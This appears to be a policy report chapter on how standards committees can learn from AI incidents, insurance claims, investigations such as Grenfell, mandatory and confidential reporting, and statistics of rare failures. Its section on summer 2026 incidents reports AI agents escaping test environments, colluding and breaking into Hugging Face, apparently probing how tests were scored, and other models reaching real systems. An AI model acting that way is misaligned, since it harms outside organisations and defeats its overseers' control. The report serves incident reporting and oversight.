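Public databases of AI incidents mostly collect news stories and reports that people send in. They are useful for finding out what can go wrong, but they are little help in judging a requirement because they don't record how much the systems were used or what share of incidents went unreported. If a database lists 100 incidents one year and 200 the next while use triples, the rate of incidents has fallen by a third, assuming the same share was listed each year. If wider press coverage made each incident twice as likely to be listed, the rate has fallen by two thirds.

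*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) makes a rough comparison of AI incidents with usage by plotting an index of one against an index of the other, and discusses biases in both. The ratio might indicate a trend if the biases stay constant, but publicity and reporting habits change quickly. NHTSA could check its reports of air bag deaths against a census, but there is no equivalent census of AI incidents.

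A standards committee needs to know which requirements each product met, as well as the incident rate for the whole industry. Researchers often can't work this out for a chatbot, because an entry may name it without giving its version, settings or safeguards. The simplest improvement would be for developers to give each version an identifier, publish how much people use it and list the standards it meets. Investigators could then identify the requirements a chatbot met, as NHTSA does for a car from its model and year.

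### Insurance claims as feedback

Insurers have a financial reason to learn which precautions prevent losses. They founded UL in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. Trout and colleagues want the industry to play a similar part for AI agents, and propose that insurers pool claims and other reports in a shared database with common categories and require a technical investigation before settling a major claim. Standards bodies would then update their standards as incident trends emerge. The lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risks and would benefit if this market grew, but the proposal deserves attention because insurers hold records that standards committees lack.

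Trout and colleagues' main precedent is the Closed Claims Project, which pooled medical malpractice claims and turned the findings into recommended practice. They say this helped to sharply reduce deaths. Claims files like these can show how patients were harmed, but they omit unharmed patients, so they can't provide a rate of harm on their own.

AI insurers could do better, because they know who holds a policy as well as who claims. An insurer could compare claims from policyholders that meet a standard with claims from those that do not, although companies that choose to meet a standard may also be more careful in other ways, as certified workplaces were. Trout and colleagues also suggest that carriers report how many AI policies are in force. That count would be a very rough measure of exposure, since one policyholder may run an agent ten times a day and another a million times.

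Insurers would currently struggle even to count their AI claims. Most of the risk falls under what the industry calls silent coverage, meaning policies for cyberattacks or professional mistakes that neither explicitly include nor exclude AI. An insurer that pays for an error under such a policy may never record that an AI agent made it.

Insurers have begun to exclude AI risks explicitly, which makes policies clearer but removes losses from the claims data. Claims could then fall simply because fewer policies cover these losses. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding some losses that insurers can't yet bear, such as those caused by a failure at the company that supplies the underlying model. Three suppliers account for over 80% of deployments, so one faulty model could harm thousands of businesses at once. Writers of standards for AI models need to know about these failures, but claims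 data would omit them.

Confidentiality also limits the data available to standards writers. Insurers compete on what they know about risk, and the parties to a lawsuit often agree not to discuss the case when they settle. Trout and colleagues expect private loss data to soon lose its commercial value because AI changes so fast, which should make insurers more willing to share it. But the data would become less useful to standards writers at the same rate. According to the Trout report, the length of task that agents can complete doubles about every four months. If that continues, a claim that takes two years to settle will involve a system that is six doublings out of date.

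Committees should ask insurers for an anonymous notice when a policyholder first reports a loss. The notice should give the system's version and the safeguards in use, and committees should treat the final payment as a later correction. The payment is a poor measure of harm because it depends on the policy's limits and on whether the victim had a good lawyer. Insurers should also send notices of claims they refuse, because a policy exclusion does not change what caused the failure.

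## Incident reports and investigations of single failures

Standards writers can learn from injury statistics and insurance claims that a product keeps failing, but rarely why. Investigators of a single failure examine the wreckage, read the records, interview people who were there and, if they can, reproduce the failure. They can then establish the chain of causes that led to the harm, and may find that a requirement was missing or tested the wrong thing.

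Investigating one failure can't show how often the same thing will happen, because nobody investigates the cases where nothing went wrong. It also can't show whether a new requirement will work, since nobody has applied it yet. Even a correct finding changes nothing unless it reaches someone able and willing to revise the requirement. In England, evidence about dangerous cladding reached the right government department 15 years before the Grenfell Tower fire.

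### What the government knew before Grenfell

On 14 June 2017 a fire started in a fourth-floor kitchen in Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London. It got into the outer wall, reached the roof in about 20 minutes, and killed 72 people. During a recent refurbishment, builders had covered the tower with panels made of two thin aluminium sheets around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that melts and burns. The public inquiry concluded in 2019 that these panels were the main reason the fire spread. The *Grenfell Tower Inquiry: Phase 2 Report* (2024) explains how such panels came to be used on a tall building.

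English building regulations required outer walls to resist the spread of fire adequately, and government guidance called Approved Document B explained how to achieve this. For the surface of cladding on tall buildings, the guidance accepted a Class 0 rating, which was based on small tests of how readily a product's surface burned. In these tests, a panel's aluminium surface could shield the plastic behind it, so the panel could be rated Class 0 and still fuel a large fire.

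Warnings began in 1991, when a fire at Knowsley Heights, near Liverpool, spread up the outside of an 11-storey block behind its cladding. In 1999 a fire at Garnock Court in Irvine, Scotland, spread up a 14-storey block within minutes, and one man died. A parliamentary committee investigated the risk and recommended that cladding on tall buildings should either be entirely non-combustible or pass a full-scale fire test. It urged the government not to wait for a fire that killed many people before acting.

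The department in charge of building regulations then paid the Building Research Establishment (BRE) to test cladding at full scale. BRE had been the government's building laboratory until ministers privatised it in 1997. In 2001 its staff set fire to a test wall covered in aluminium panels with a plain polyethylene core, the type later used at Grenfell. The panels had a Class 0 rating, yet they burned so violently that the staff stopped the test within minutes. BRE reported the results to the department in 2002.

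A single test was enough to show that the guidance was wrong. It treated Class 0 as sufficient protection for the surface of a tall building's walls, but a Class 0 panel burned violently in the test. Officials did not need to know how many buildings had such panels before correcting the guidance.

### Where the evidence stopped

The department did not publish the results of the 2001 test, and it kept Class 0 when it revised the guidance in 2006. BRE had observed and recorded the failure, the writers of the guidance had the report, and it was clear which provision was at fault. The only remaining step was for the department to change the provision. Architects and building inspectors, who might have acted on the results or demanded a change, never saw them.

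BRE also lost evidence at an earlier stage, when it investigated real fires for the department. The inquiry found that BRE's reports on Knowsley Heights and Garnock Court missed important causes. The reports gave officials the false impression that the regulations and guidance were working. A weak investigation can therefore do more harm than none, because it reassures people who would otherwise keep asking questions.

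The department had later chances too. A fire at Lakanal House in south London killed six people in 2009. In 2013 the coroner asked the department to review the guidance, but it had not issued a revised edition by the time Grenfell burned. In 2014 cladding specialists told the official who looked after the guidance that builders were using polyethylene panels on tall buildings and that the text was unclear. He agreed to publish a clarification, but none appeared.

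The inquiry blamed poor supervision of that official and a push for deregulation so strong that the department delayed or ignored even matters of life and death. It also found that manufacturers had been dishonest, including Arconic, which made the panels and concealed how badly they burned when folded into the box-like shape used at Grenfell. A better-run department could have stopped its own guidance from making the panels look acceptable, though it would not have removed every cause of the fire.

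NHTSA, the US car safety agency, also both wrote the requirements and paid for the research, but it published its evaluations, including the ones that embarrassed it. If BRE's results had been public in 2002, a competitor, an insurer or a journalist could have asked why Class 0 was still in the guidance.

### What Grenfell could not establish

After the fire, officials searched for similar panels and found them on several hundred tall buildings in England, most of which had never had a serious fire. If 400 buildings had carried the panels for an average of five years, one disaster in those 2,000 building-years would be consistent with a yearly risk per building between about 1 in 360 and 1 in 79,000. Explaining this fire in great detail would not necessarily narrow that range.

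In December 2018 the government banned combustible materials from the outer walls of new blocks of flats over 18 metres tall. The mechanism gives a strong reason to expect the ban to help, but its effect depends on whether builders follow it, what they use instead, and how those walls perform after 20 years of weather and repairs. The inquiry could not examine any of these.

### The breach of Hugging Face

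In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents for their ability to carry out cyberattacks when the agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had instructed them to do this. *What went wrong* (Gold, 2026), written for CNN within two weeks of the incident, describes a single model that broke out while trying to do well in a test.

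Later investigations changed this account. OpenAI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, each published a technical report on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

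These details affect which requirement would help. Requiring developers to store the answers more securely would make sense if the agents were after the answers, but it would do little about agents looking for the scoring method. A rule about containing a single agent would not address the contact between agents. Because OpenAI was investigating its own failure, a second account from outside the company was valuable.

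Other incidents that summer happened differently. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which models had reached real systems, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. The runs used test environments from outside suppliers. OpenAI disclosed a similar case in an environment run by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems. Irregular later said that the incidents its customers had publicly disclosed all came from the same problem in one test scenario.

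A database would probably list those disclosures as separate incidents, but for a standards committee they are closer to one failure that occurred several times. One requirement about checking outside test environments might have prevented them all. It would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because there the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in OpenAI's own environment.

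Anthropic's review also includes a measure of exposure (here, the number of runs), which incident reports usually lack. Three cases in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000. But this rate would be a poor forecast for other tests, since the risk was presumably much higher in a wrongly configured environment than in a properly isolated one.

### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA (the National Security Agency) and CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train and test AI agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that a recent executive order tells agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI, so the document uses that term throughout.

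NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set, explicitly or implicitly, to define the task or keep humans in charge. The incident need not affect anyone outside the company. A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one. If an agent finds a way out of its test environment but staff stop the run before the agent leaves, that is probably a near miss.

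The word "uninstructed" excludes from the definition anything an operator or an attacker told the agent to do. An attacker may, for example, hide instructions in a web page that the agent reads (prompt injection) or secretly alter a model so that it misbehaves when given a signal. The agencies count the resulting actions as instructed. The definition also excludes a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, unless the advice breaks a limit the operator set.

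A committee has good reason to separate attacks from incidents in which an agent exceeds its task with no attacker involved, because attacks call for better defences and the other incidents call for better control of the agent. But staff who discover that an agent has deleted a customer's files won't know at first whether it read a hidden instruction from an attacker. They have to investigate before they can classify the event, and a company that prefers not to report a control incident has some incentive to suspect an attacker.

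Developers can also interpret "reasonably foreseeable" differently. One might record a near miss whenever it finds a badly configured test environment, and another only when an agent tries to leave the environment. The first could report 500 near misses and the second five, even though the second is no safer. The agencies list severity scores as future work, and the counts will not be comparable until those scores exist.

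### Sharing reports with CAISSI and the NSA

According to the National Law Review, a developer should first meet its legal duties to report, then voluntarily share details of incidents and near misses with CAISSI, NIST's centre for AI standards and testing, and with a similar centre at the NSA. The agencies ask that these reports focus on what the agent did without permission and why, as well as which systems it compromised. Standards writers most need the account of what the agent did and why, because a list of compromised systems would not show them how the damage happened.

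NIST writes standards and guidelines, so incident reports could reach a standards writer directly, which rarely happens with audits or insurance claims. Grenfell is a reason not to rely on this alone, because the department that received BRE's results also wrote the guidance. Regularly publishing the failure mechanisms CAISI learns about, without naming the companies, would do more for other committees and for CAISI's own discipline.

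Legal concerns may discourage companies from sharing their investigations. The National Law Review article, by a lawyer who advises on AI, points out that the document does not mention legal privilege, the rule that protects a client's confidential dealings with its lawyers. It suggests that companies preserve privilege by running investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. This is sensible for a company that expects to be sued, but a company that shares a privileged report may lose the privilege, so CAISSI might never see the most candid account of a failure.

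Under the practices, a developer should also check that its strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it. A successful replay shows that the new controls can stop that sequence of actions, though the next agent may take another route. Replays are harder to interpret than fire tests because an AI system can behave differently each time under similar conditions. Investigators can partly address this by running the saved version of the system many times. If agents broke out in 30 of 100 replays under the old controls and in none under the new ones, the developer would have evidence that its remedy works in that situation, though the replays would not show how often the situation arises.

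### Outsiders and late notification

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues that NIST's practices neglect the organisations that agents break into. He writes that four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October 2026, but his own tally suggests the true number is over 80. He says about half of the incidents reached an outside party. None of these outside parties was training or testing an agent at the time, so none belonged to the main audience of NIST's document.

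This is partly unfair, because under the practices, developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those that were not its final target, and share timelines with them. Developers should also set up a channel through which outsiders can report problems. His better point is that the developer's records show what an agent tried to do, but often only the outside organisation has records of what happened as a result. Hugging Face, for example, recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents that attacked it.

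Those records may no longer exist when someone asks for them, because many companies delete logs after 90 days and may not learn of an incident before then. Of the affected organisations that Anthropic could reach, two had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them. The TechRadar article gives three examples of delays. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies.

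The first figure is a delay in detecting an event, the second in notifying the victim and the third in confirming what happened. All three come from someone whose company sells security services, so nobody should base a deadline on them without confirmation from the developers' own statements. The dates of the July breach are better documented and show a much shorter delay. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

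Longer delays are still plausible. Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July covered breaches going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency, so the earliest had gone unreported for about three months. Standards writers should ask developers to record when an event began, when they detected it and when they notified those affected. Without these dates, a committee can't tell whether to demand better monitoring or faster notification.

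### NIST's plans for incident guidance

The October practices cover only a small part of what can go wrong with AI, and NIST is planning broader guidance. It held a workshop in May 2026 with more than 400 participants and summarised it in report IR 8621, which NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced on 2 November. At the workshop, Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident Management* (2026) proposed two categories of incident: attacks on AI systems, and harm caused by the misuse or malfunction of AI systems.

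The first category would cover the prompt injections that the October definition excludes. But the second category requires harm, while a control incident does not, so an agent that leaves its test environment and does no damage would count under the October practices but not under the May proposal. NIST will have to reconcile the two if it wants companies to keep one set of records.

Participants at the workshop asked for common report formats and consistent terms for classifying incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They also wanted contracts that require suppliers to preserve evidence and report incidents. A hospital that uses an AI system may depend on a reseller, a cloud provider and the developer, any of whom may hold the log needed to explain a failure. Like NIST's study of monitoring, IR 8621 collects practitioners' opinions,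 so it is better evidence of what they find difficult than of what would work.

NIST's main guidance on responding to cyber incidents is SP 800-61. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) traces it to a 1991 document. The current edition, from April 2025, replaced one from 2012. NIST now plans to adapt it for AI. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that a Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm.

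NIST is less committed to Part B, although Part B would cover the failures that standards writers know least about. Security teams have decades of practice with attacks, but few organisations have a routine for investigating why an AI system gave a patient the wrong dose, and many would not treat such an error as an incident.

### Who must report, and to whom

Several laws and codes require developers to report some AI incidents. They differ in what they count and in who receives the report:

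| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publication | Route to standards writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk system leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | National authority, which informs the Commission | None required | Indirect: a government can object to a harmonised standard |
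| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Similar harms involving the most advanced models; serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | None required | The AI Office can use reports when the code is revised |
| California, SB 53 | Injury or death from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | Yearly anonymous summary from 2027 | None required |
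| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Largely as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly report | None required |
| October 2026 practices | Control incidents and near misses | None in law | CAISSI and the NSA | Encouraged where appropriate | CAISSI belongs to NIST |

The breach of Hugging Face probably fell under none of these rules. Article 73 would not have applied, because the agents were not part of a high-risk system on the European market. The breach probably didn't qualify under California's law, which covers loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and deception only if it occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's law was not yet in force.

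The EU code, which OpenAI has signed, comes closest to requiring a report. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when they learn that their model was involved. OpenAI would have had until 25 July, if the code covers a model still in testing. The voluntary American practices plainly cover such a breach, but they appeared three months later. Most of the mandatory rules therefore did not require anyone to report the best-documented failure of AI agents so far.

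These deadlines also start only when the developer becomes aware of the incident or decides that one has occurred. A developer can therefore take 72 days to notice an incident without missing any of them. Shortening a deadline from 15 days to three would make little difference in such cases, but requiring developers to look for incidents might help.

More reporting duties are slowly coming in the United States. A Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks to CISA, but the detailed rule was still awaiting White House review in November 2026, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026).

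### A common reporting format

A developer whose model fails in several places may have to describe the same event on several forms. The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) proposed a shared format with 29 fields, seven of them compulsory, including the harm, the people affected and the AI system involved. The European Commission said it wanted its draft guidance on Article 73 to fit with this work.

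Keeping most fields optional makes the format easier for governments to adopt and for reporters to fill in soon after an event. But reporters are likely to skip the details that a committee needs to connect a failure to a requirement, such as the system's version and safeguards. A follow-up form, due once the investigation ends, could require those details without slowing the first report.

To make national totals comparable, governments would also have to agree on which incidents must be reported, not just on a common form. A country that collects near misses will report far more incidents than one that collects only deaths and serious injuries, even if both use the same form. Agreeing on these rules is harder than agreeing on a form because each government has written its own into law. In the meantime, each report could state which rule triggered it, so that researchers can compare incidents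 reported under similar rules.

### Mandatory or no-blame reporting

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The FAA, the American aviation regulator, responded by setting up a reporting scheme. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA has run the scheme since 1976. NASA's staff remove identifying details before sharing a report. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA normally waives the penalty. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes, which the authorities investigate separately.

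Confidential reporting works best for near misses, because often nobody outside the company would otherwise know about them, which also makes a duty to report them hard to enforce. Near misses are much more common than disasters and can reveal the same mechanism, and nuclear regulators use them to estimate the risk of an accident. But people choose what to report voluntarily, so the number of reports is a poor measure of how often something happens.

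AI developers tend to favour this approach. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) contains the view that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, presented at NIST's May workshop. The Forum distinguishes the continuous exchange of safety knowledge from formal reports to an authority after an incident. It warns against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a legal duty to report, and against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. The Forum's members would have to meet these duties, so they have a reason to want light ones. The first warning is still sound, because a developer will not describe a near miss to its competitors if doing so may start a legal case.

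The second warning is weaker because a developer can send a short notice within days and the analysis later, as the EU rules already allow. An early notice also protects those who can't protect themselves, such as a company that doesn't know an agent has its passwords.

Voluntary reporting fails in the most important case, when a company has caused serious harm and hopes nobody finds out. The manufacturers of the products used on Grenfell Tower would not have volunteered their test results. Confidentiality also contributed to the failure there, because the department kept BRE's results to itself. NASA avoids that mistake by publishing the errors people report without identifying who made them.

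The two approaches can cover different incidents, as they do in aviation. Developers should have to report any incident that seriously harms someone or reaches an outsider's systems. They could report near misses inside the company confidentially to a body with no power to punish them. CAISSI is a reasonable choice because it has no such power, but developers, especially foreign ones, may hesitate to share reports with the NSA, an intelligence agency. Engineers should also be able to report on their own, with protection against dismissal, because the promise that persuaded pilots to report covered them personally.

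Someone must then investigate the worst cases. ExecutiveGov reports that in September 2026 Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to create a five-member board that would investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI but would not regulate anyone. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, also has no power to regulate. But when it sends a recommendation to the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, the department must reply within 90 days and explain any refusal.

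The Grenfell inquiry recommended something similar for Britain, a public record of what inquiries, coroners and parliamentary committees have recommended and what the government did in response to each recommendation. Standards committees could similarly publish a reply to each investigation that finds fault with one of their requirements, and they would not need a new law to do so.

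## Estimating failures too rare to count

Standards writers often have to set requirements for disasters that have never happened, such as an AI agent shutting down a power grid, so they have no past case to investigate. They may have thousands of test results with no failures, and they need to know what level of safety those results establish.

Standards writers can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate from a record with no failures, but that limit is often far above the rate they would accept. To support a stronger claim, they need other evidence, such as knowledge of the design or records of near misses, and this evidence depends on assumptions that are hard to check.

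### What a clean record can show

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean record becomes, so the tester looks for the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

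p ≈ 3/n.

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the limit is 1 in 100. Showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the number of trials rises to about 46,000. If one failure occurs, it takes about 47,000 trials in total to support the same claim at 95% confidence.

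The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, a run this long without a failure would occur at most 5% of the time. It is easy to misread as the probability that the rate is below the limit. The limit also isn't an estimate of the rate, since a system that passes 30,000 trials might have a true failure rate of one in 20,000 or zero.

A limit of 1 in 10,000 may also offer little reassurance. At that rate, a chatbot that answers a million questions a day would fail 100 times a day.

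*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same calculation to automated cars. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars are no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the company would need to see about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Operators now report crashes, but those records accumulate only after the cars are on the road.

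Injuries are much more common than deaths, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would support the equivalent claim about injuries. A committee can learn sooner from less serious outcomes, but only if the serious ones have the same causes. The third brake light, for example, reduced rear impacts but had little or no effect on deaths.

### What breaks the calculation

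Suppose a tester runs 300 prompts 100 times each, for a total of 30,000 trials. If failure depends entirely on the prompt, the repeats add nothing, and the limit on the failure rate is 1 in 100, not the 1 in 10,000 that independent trials would give. Most real tests fall between these extremes. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, study what an assessor can still claim when tests may be correlated. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, say that independence is only approximate even for a safety monitor in a car, because its successive decisions may be linked.

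The person or program that marks the results can also miss failures. If a marker catches only half of them, 30,000 trials with no recorded failures support an upper limit of 1 in 5,000 on the failure rate.

The limit applies only to the kind of use the trials represent. If a developer tests a medical chatbot on questions written by doctors, a record without failures is little evidence of how it will handle questions from frightened patients. The limit also applies only to the system tested. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test miles as evidence for a reliability claim only if the car used the same software version for all of them. Under that rule, an AI developer who changes a model every month would have to restart the count each time.

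Discarding all the old evidence after a small change seems wasteful. Salako and Muhammad describe methods for carrying evidence over from an old version to a new one, some of which assume that the change was an improvement. A committee that allows this assumption should ask for evidence to support it, because a repair can introduce a new fault.

Running more trials does not help if the system detects the test and behaves differently, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. A record with no failures then puts an upper bound on the estimated failure rate only for situations that the system classifies as tests.

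Even a correct count of failures can mislead if nobody recorded what kind they were. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that can make a car brake, and that can fail either by braking needlessly or by not braking when it should. They show that an assessor who knows only the total number of failures can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when trying to be cautious. But the kind of failure can be hard to determine. If the car brakes and nothing happens, someone has to work out, usually by simulation, what would have happened if it hadn't braked.

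### Why testing cannot confirm extreme reliability

Aircraft makers had to estimate the rates of very rare failures long before AI developers did. Regulators wanted catastrophic failures of critical aircraft systems to occur less than once in a billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argued that no available method could confirm such a low rate for complex software before it was used.

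They start with an observer who has no prior idea of the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the observer's probability that the system will run for another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, this is one half, so software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer must first see a billion hours without failure, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine or 114 years on a thousand machines.

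Testers also repair the faults they find, but later repairs tend to improve reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini report that between the 40th and 130th failures of a military-style command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so those that remain rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

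Evidence from outside the test helps less than engineers might hope. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer again starts with no prior idea of how reliable it is, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is a 1 in 12 chance that the next product will fall short. Some engineers have several teams write the same program so that correct versions can outvote a faulty one, but the versions tend to fail together on difficult inputs. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

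Littlewood and Strigini argue that the makers of extremely reliable software would not know they had succeeded until it had been in use for a very long time. They do not deny that such software can exist.

### Replies based on prior evidence and design

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, object that Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out everything engineers know before a car reaches the road. Suppose a company is 90% confident, before road testing, that its cars meet a goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers. To be cautious, Zhao and colleagues assign the remaining 10% probability to the cars being only just worse than human drivers, because that possibility is the hardest to rule out.

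The company then starts with odds of 9 to 1 in its favour. For 95% confidence it needs odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to improve the odds by a factor of only 19/9, or about 2.1. With h for the human death rate and g for the goal, both per mile, the necessary number of miles n satisfies

e^(n(h − g)) = 19/9.

This comes to 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. A company that is only 10% confident at the start must improve its odds by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles.

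The reply is sound, but it depends on justifying the 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the confidence could come from a simple, separate safety system that stops the car, since engineers can check such a system by conventional methods. But *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that machine learning itself rules out most established ways of gaining assurance. An AI developer's 90% might then be little more than expert judgement, and experts badly misjudged the biology trial. A committee that lets prior confidence reduce the amount of testing should therefore require the developer to publish the evidence for that confidence.

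In a later review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini stood by their basic argument but rejected the fixed numerical limits that others had attributed to them. The level of dependability that anyone can show depends on the system and the evidence. Faster computers make it possible to simulate far more testing, though doubts then shift to whether the simulation is accurate and the results are marked correctly. Littlewood and Strigini also put more emphasis on the probability that a program contains no faults at all. This is useful for a short program that cuts off the power, but it is hard to see how it could apply to a language model.

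Littlewood and Strigini also complain that standards writers have learned little about their own recommendations. IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends stricter practices for more critical software, yet engineers do not agree on how reliable they can assume a system is if its makers followed those practices. Nobody routinely collects even simple evidence, such as how often "proved" properties turn out to be false. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software while acknowledging that such testing can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability.

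When failures are too rare to count, the most practical approach is to avoid depending on extreme reliability. Under guidelines for British nuclear power in the early 1990s, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from something other than the software.

AI standards writers could also estimate rare failures by multiplying the failure rates of separate parts of a system. Suppose an agent attempts a destructive action once in 1,000 tasks and a separate barrier misses one attempt in 1,000. If the barrier's failures are unrelated to the agent's, the action succeeds once in a million tasks. But if the barrier is a similar AI model, vulnerable to the same tricks, it may miss one attempt in ten, and the action then succeeds once in 10,000 tasks. A block on network access is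 therefore a better barrier than another model, and its makers can test it separately.

### Near misses at nuclear plants

Damage to a reactor's core is too rare for regulators to learn much by counting accidents. In 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme to learn from events that stopped short of core damage. Its staff read inspection reports and the reports that plants file about unusual events. For each serious event, they calculate the probability that it would have led to core damage. They call the event a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

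The fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama in March 1975 is one of the worst in the records. Workers were using a candle to look for air leaks where cables passed through a wall. The flame ignited the foam around the cables, and the fire damaged more than 1,600 of them. One reactor lost its emergency cooling systems, so the operators lowered its pressure to let ordinary pumps supply water. When they later lost control of the pressure for several hours, a small pump meant for another purpose helped keep the core covered, and the core was not damaged.

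To analyse such an event, staff start with a model of the plant that lists the sequences of failures that lead to core damage. They mark the equipment that failed in the event as failed, and leave the equipment that worked with its usual chance of failing, because it might have failed on another day. They then add up the probabilities of all the sequences that remain possible.

Invented figures show the arithmetic. Suppose the fire left two ways to cool the core, and each had a 30% chance of failing. If these failures were independent, the probability of core damage would be 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. Now suppose that there was also a 10% chance of the fire reaching a cable that both depended on. The probability becomes

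0.1 + 0.9 × 0.09 ≈ 18%.

An analyst who overlooked the shared cable would get an estimate half as large. The result is therefore only as accurate as the model, and accidents often result from connections that engineers did not think of.

For the real fire, the probability was above 10%, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*. The nonprofit, which follows nuclear safety, reports that the NRC programme evaluated 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005:

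| Probability of core damage | Number above this level |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 262 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 237 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 166 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26 |
| 1 in 100 | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 3 |

Adding the probabilities gives a rough measure of how close the whole industry came to an accident. The top three events must account for at least a third of that total, so one missing report about an event as serious as Browns Ferry would distort it more than hundreds of missing reports about minor events. Only 25 events fall in the lowest band, between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. Minor events should outnumber serious ones, so reporting or screening may have missed many minor events.

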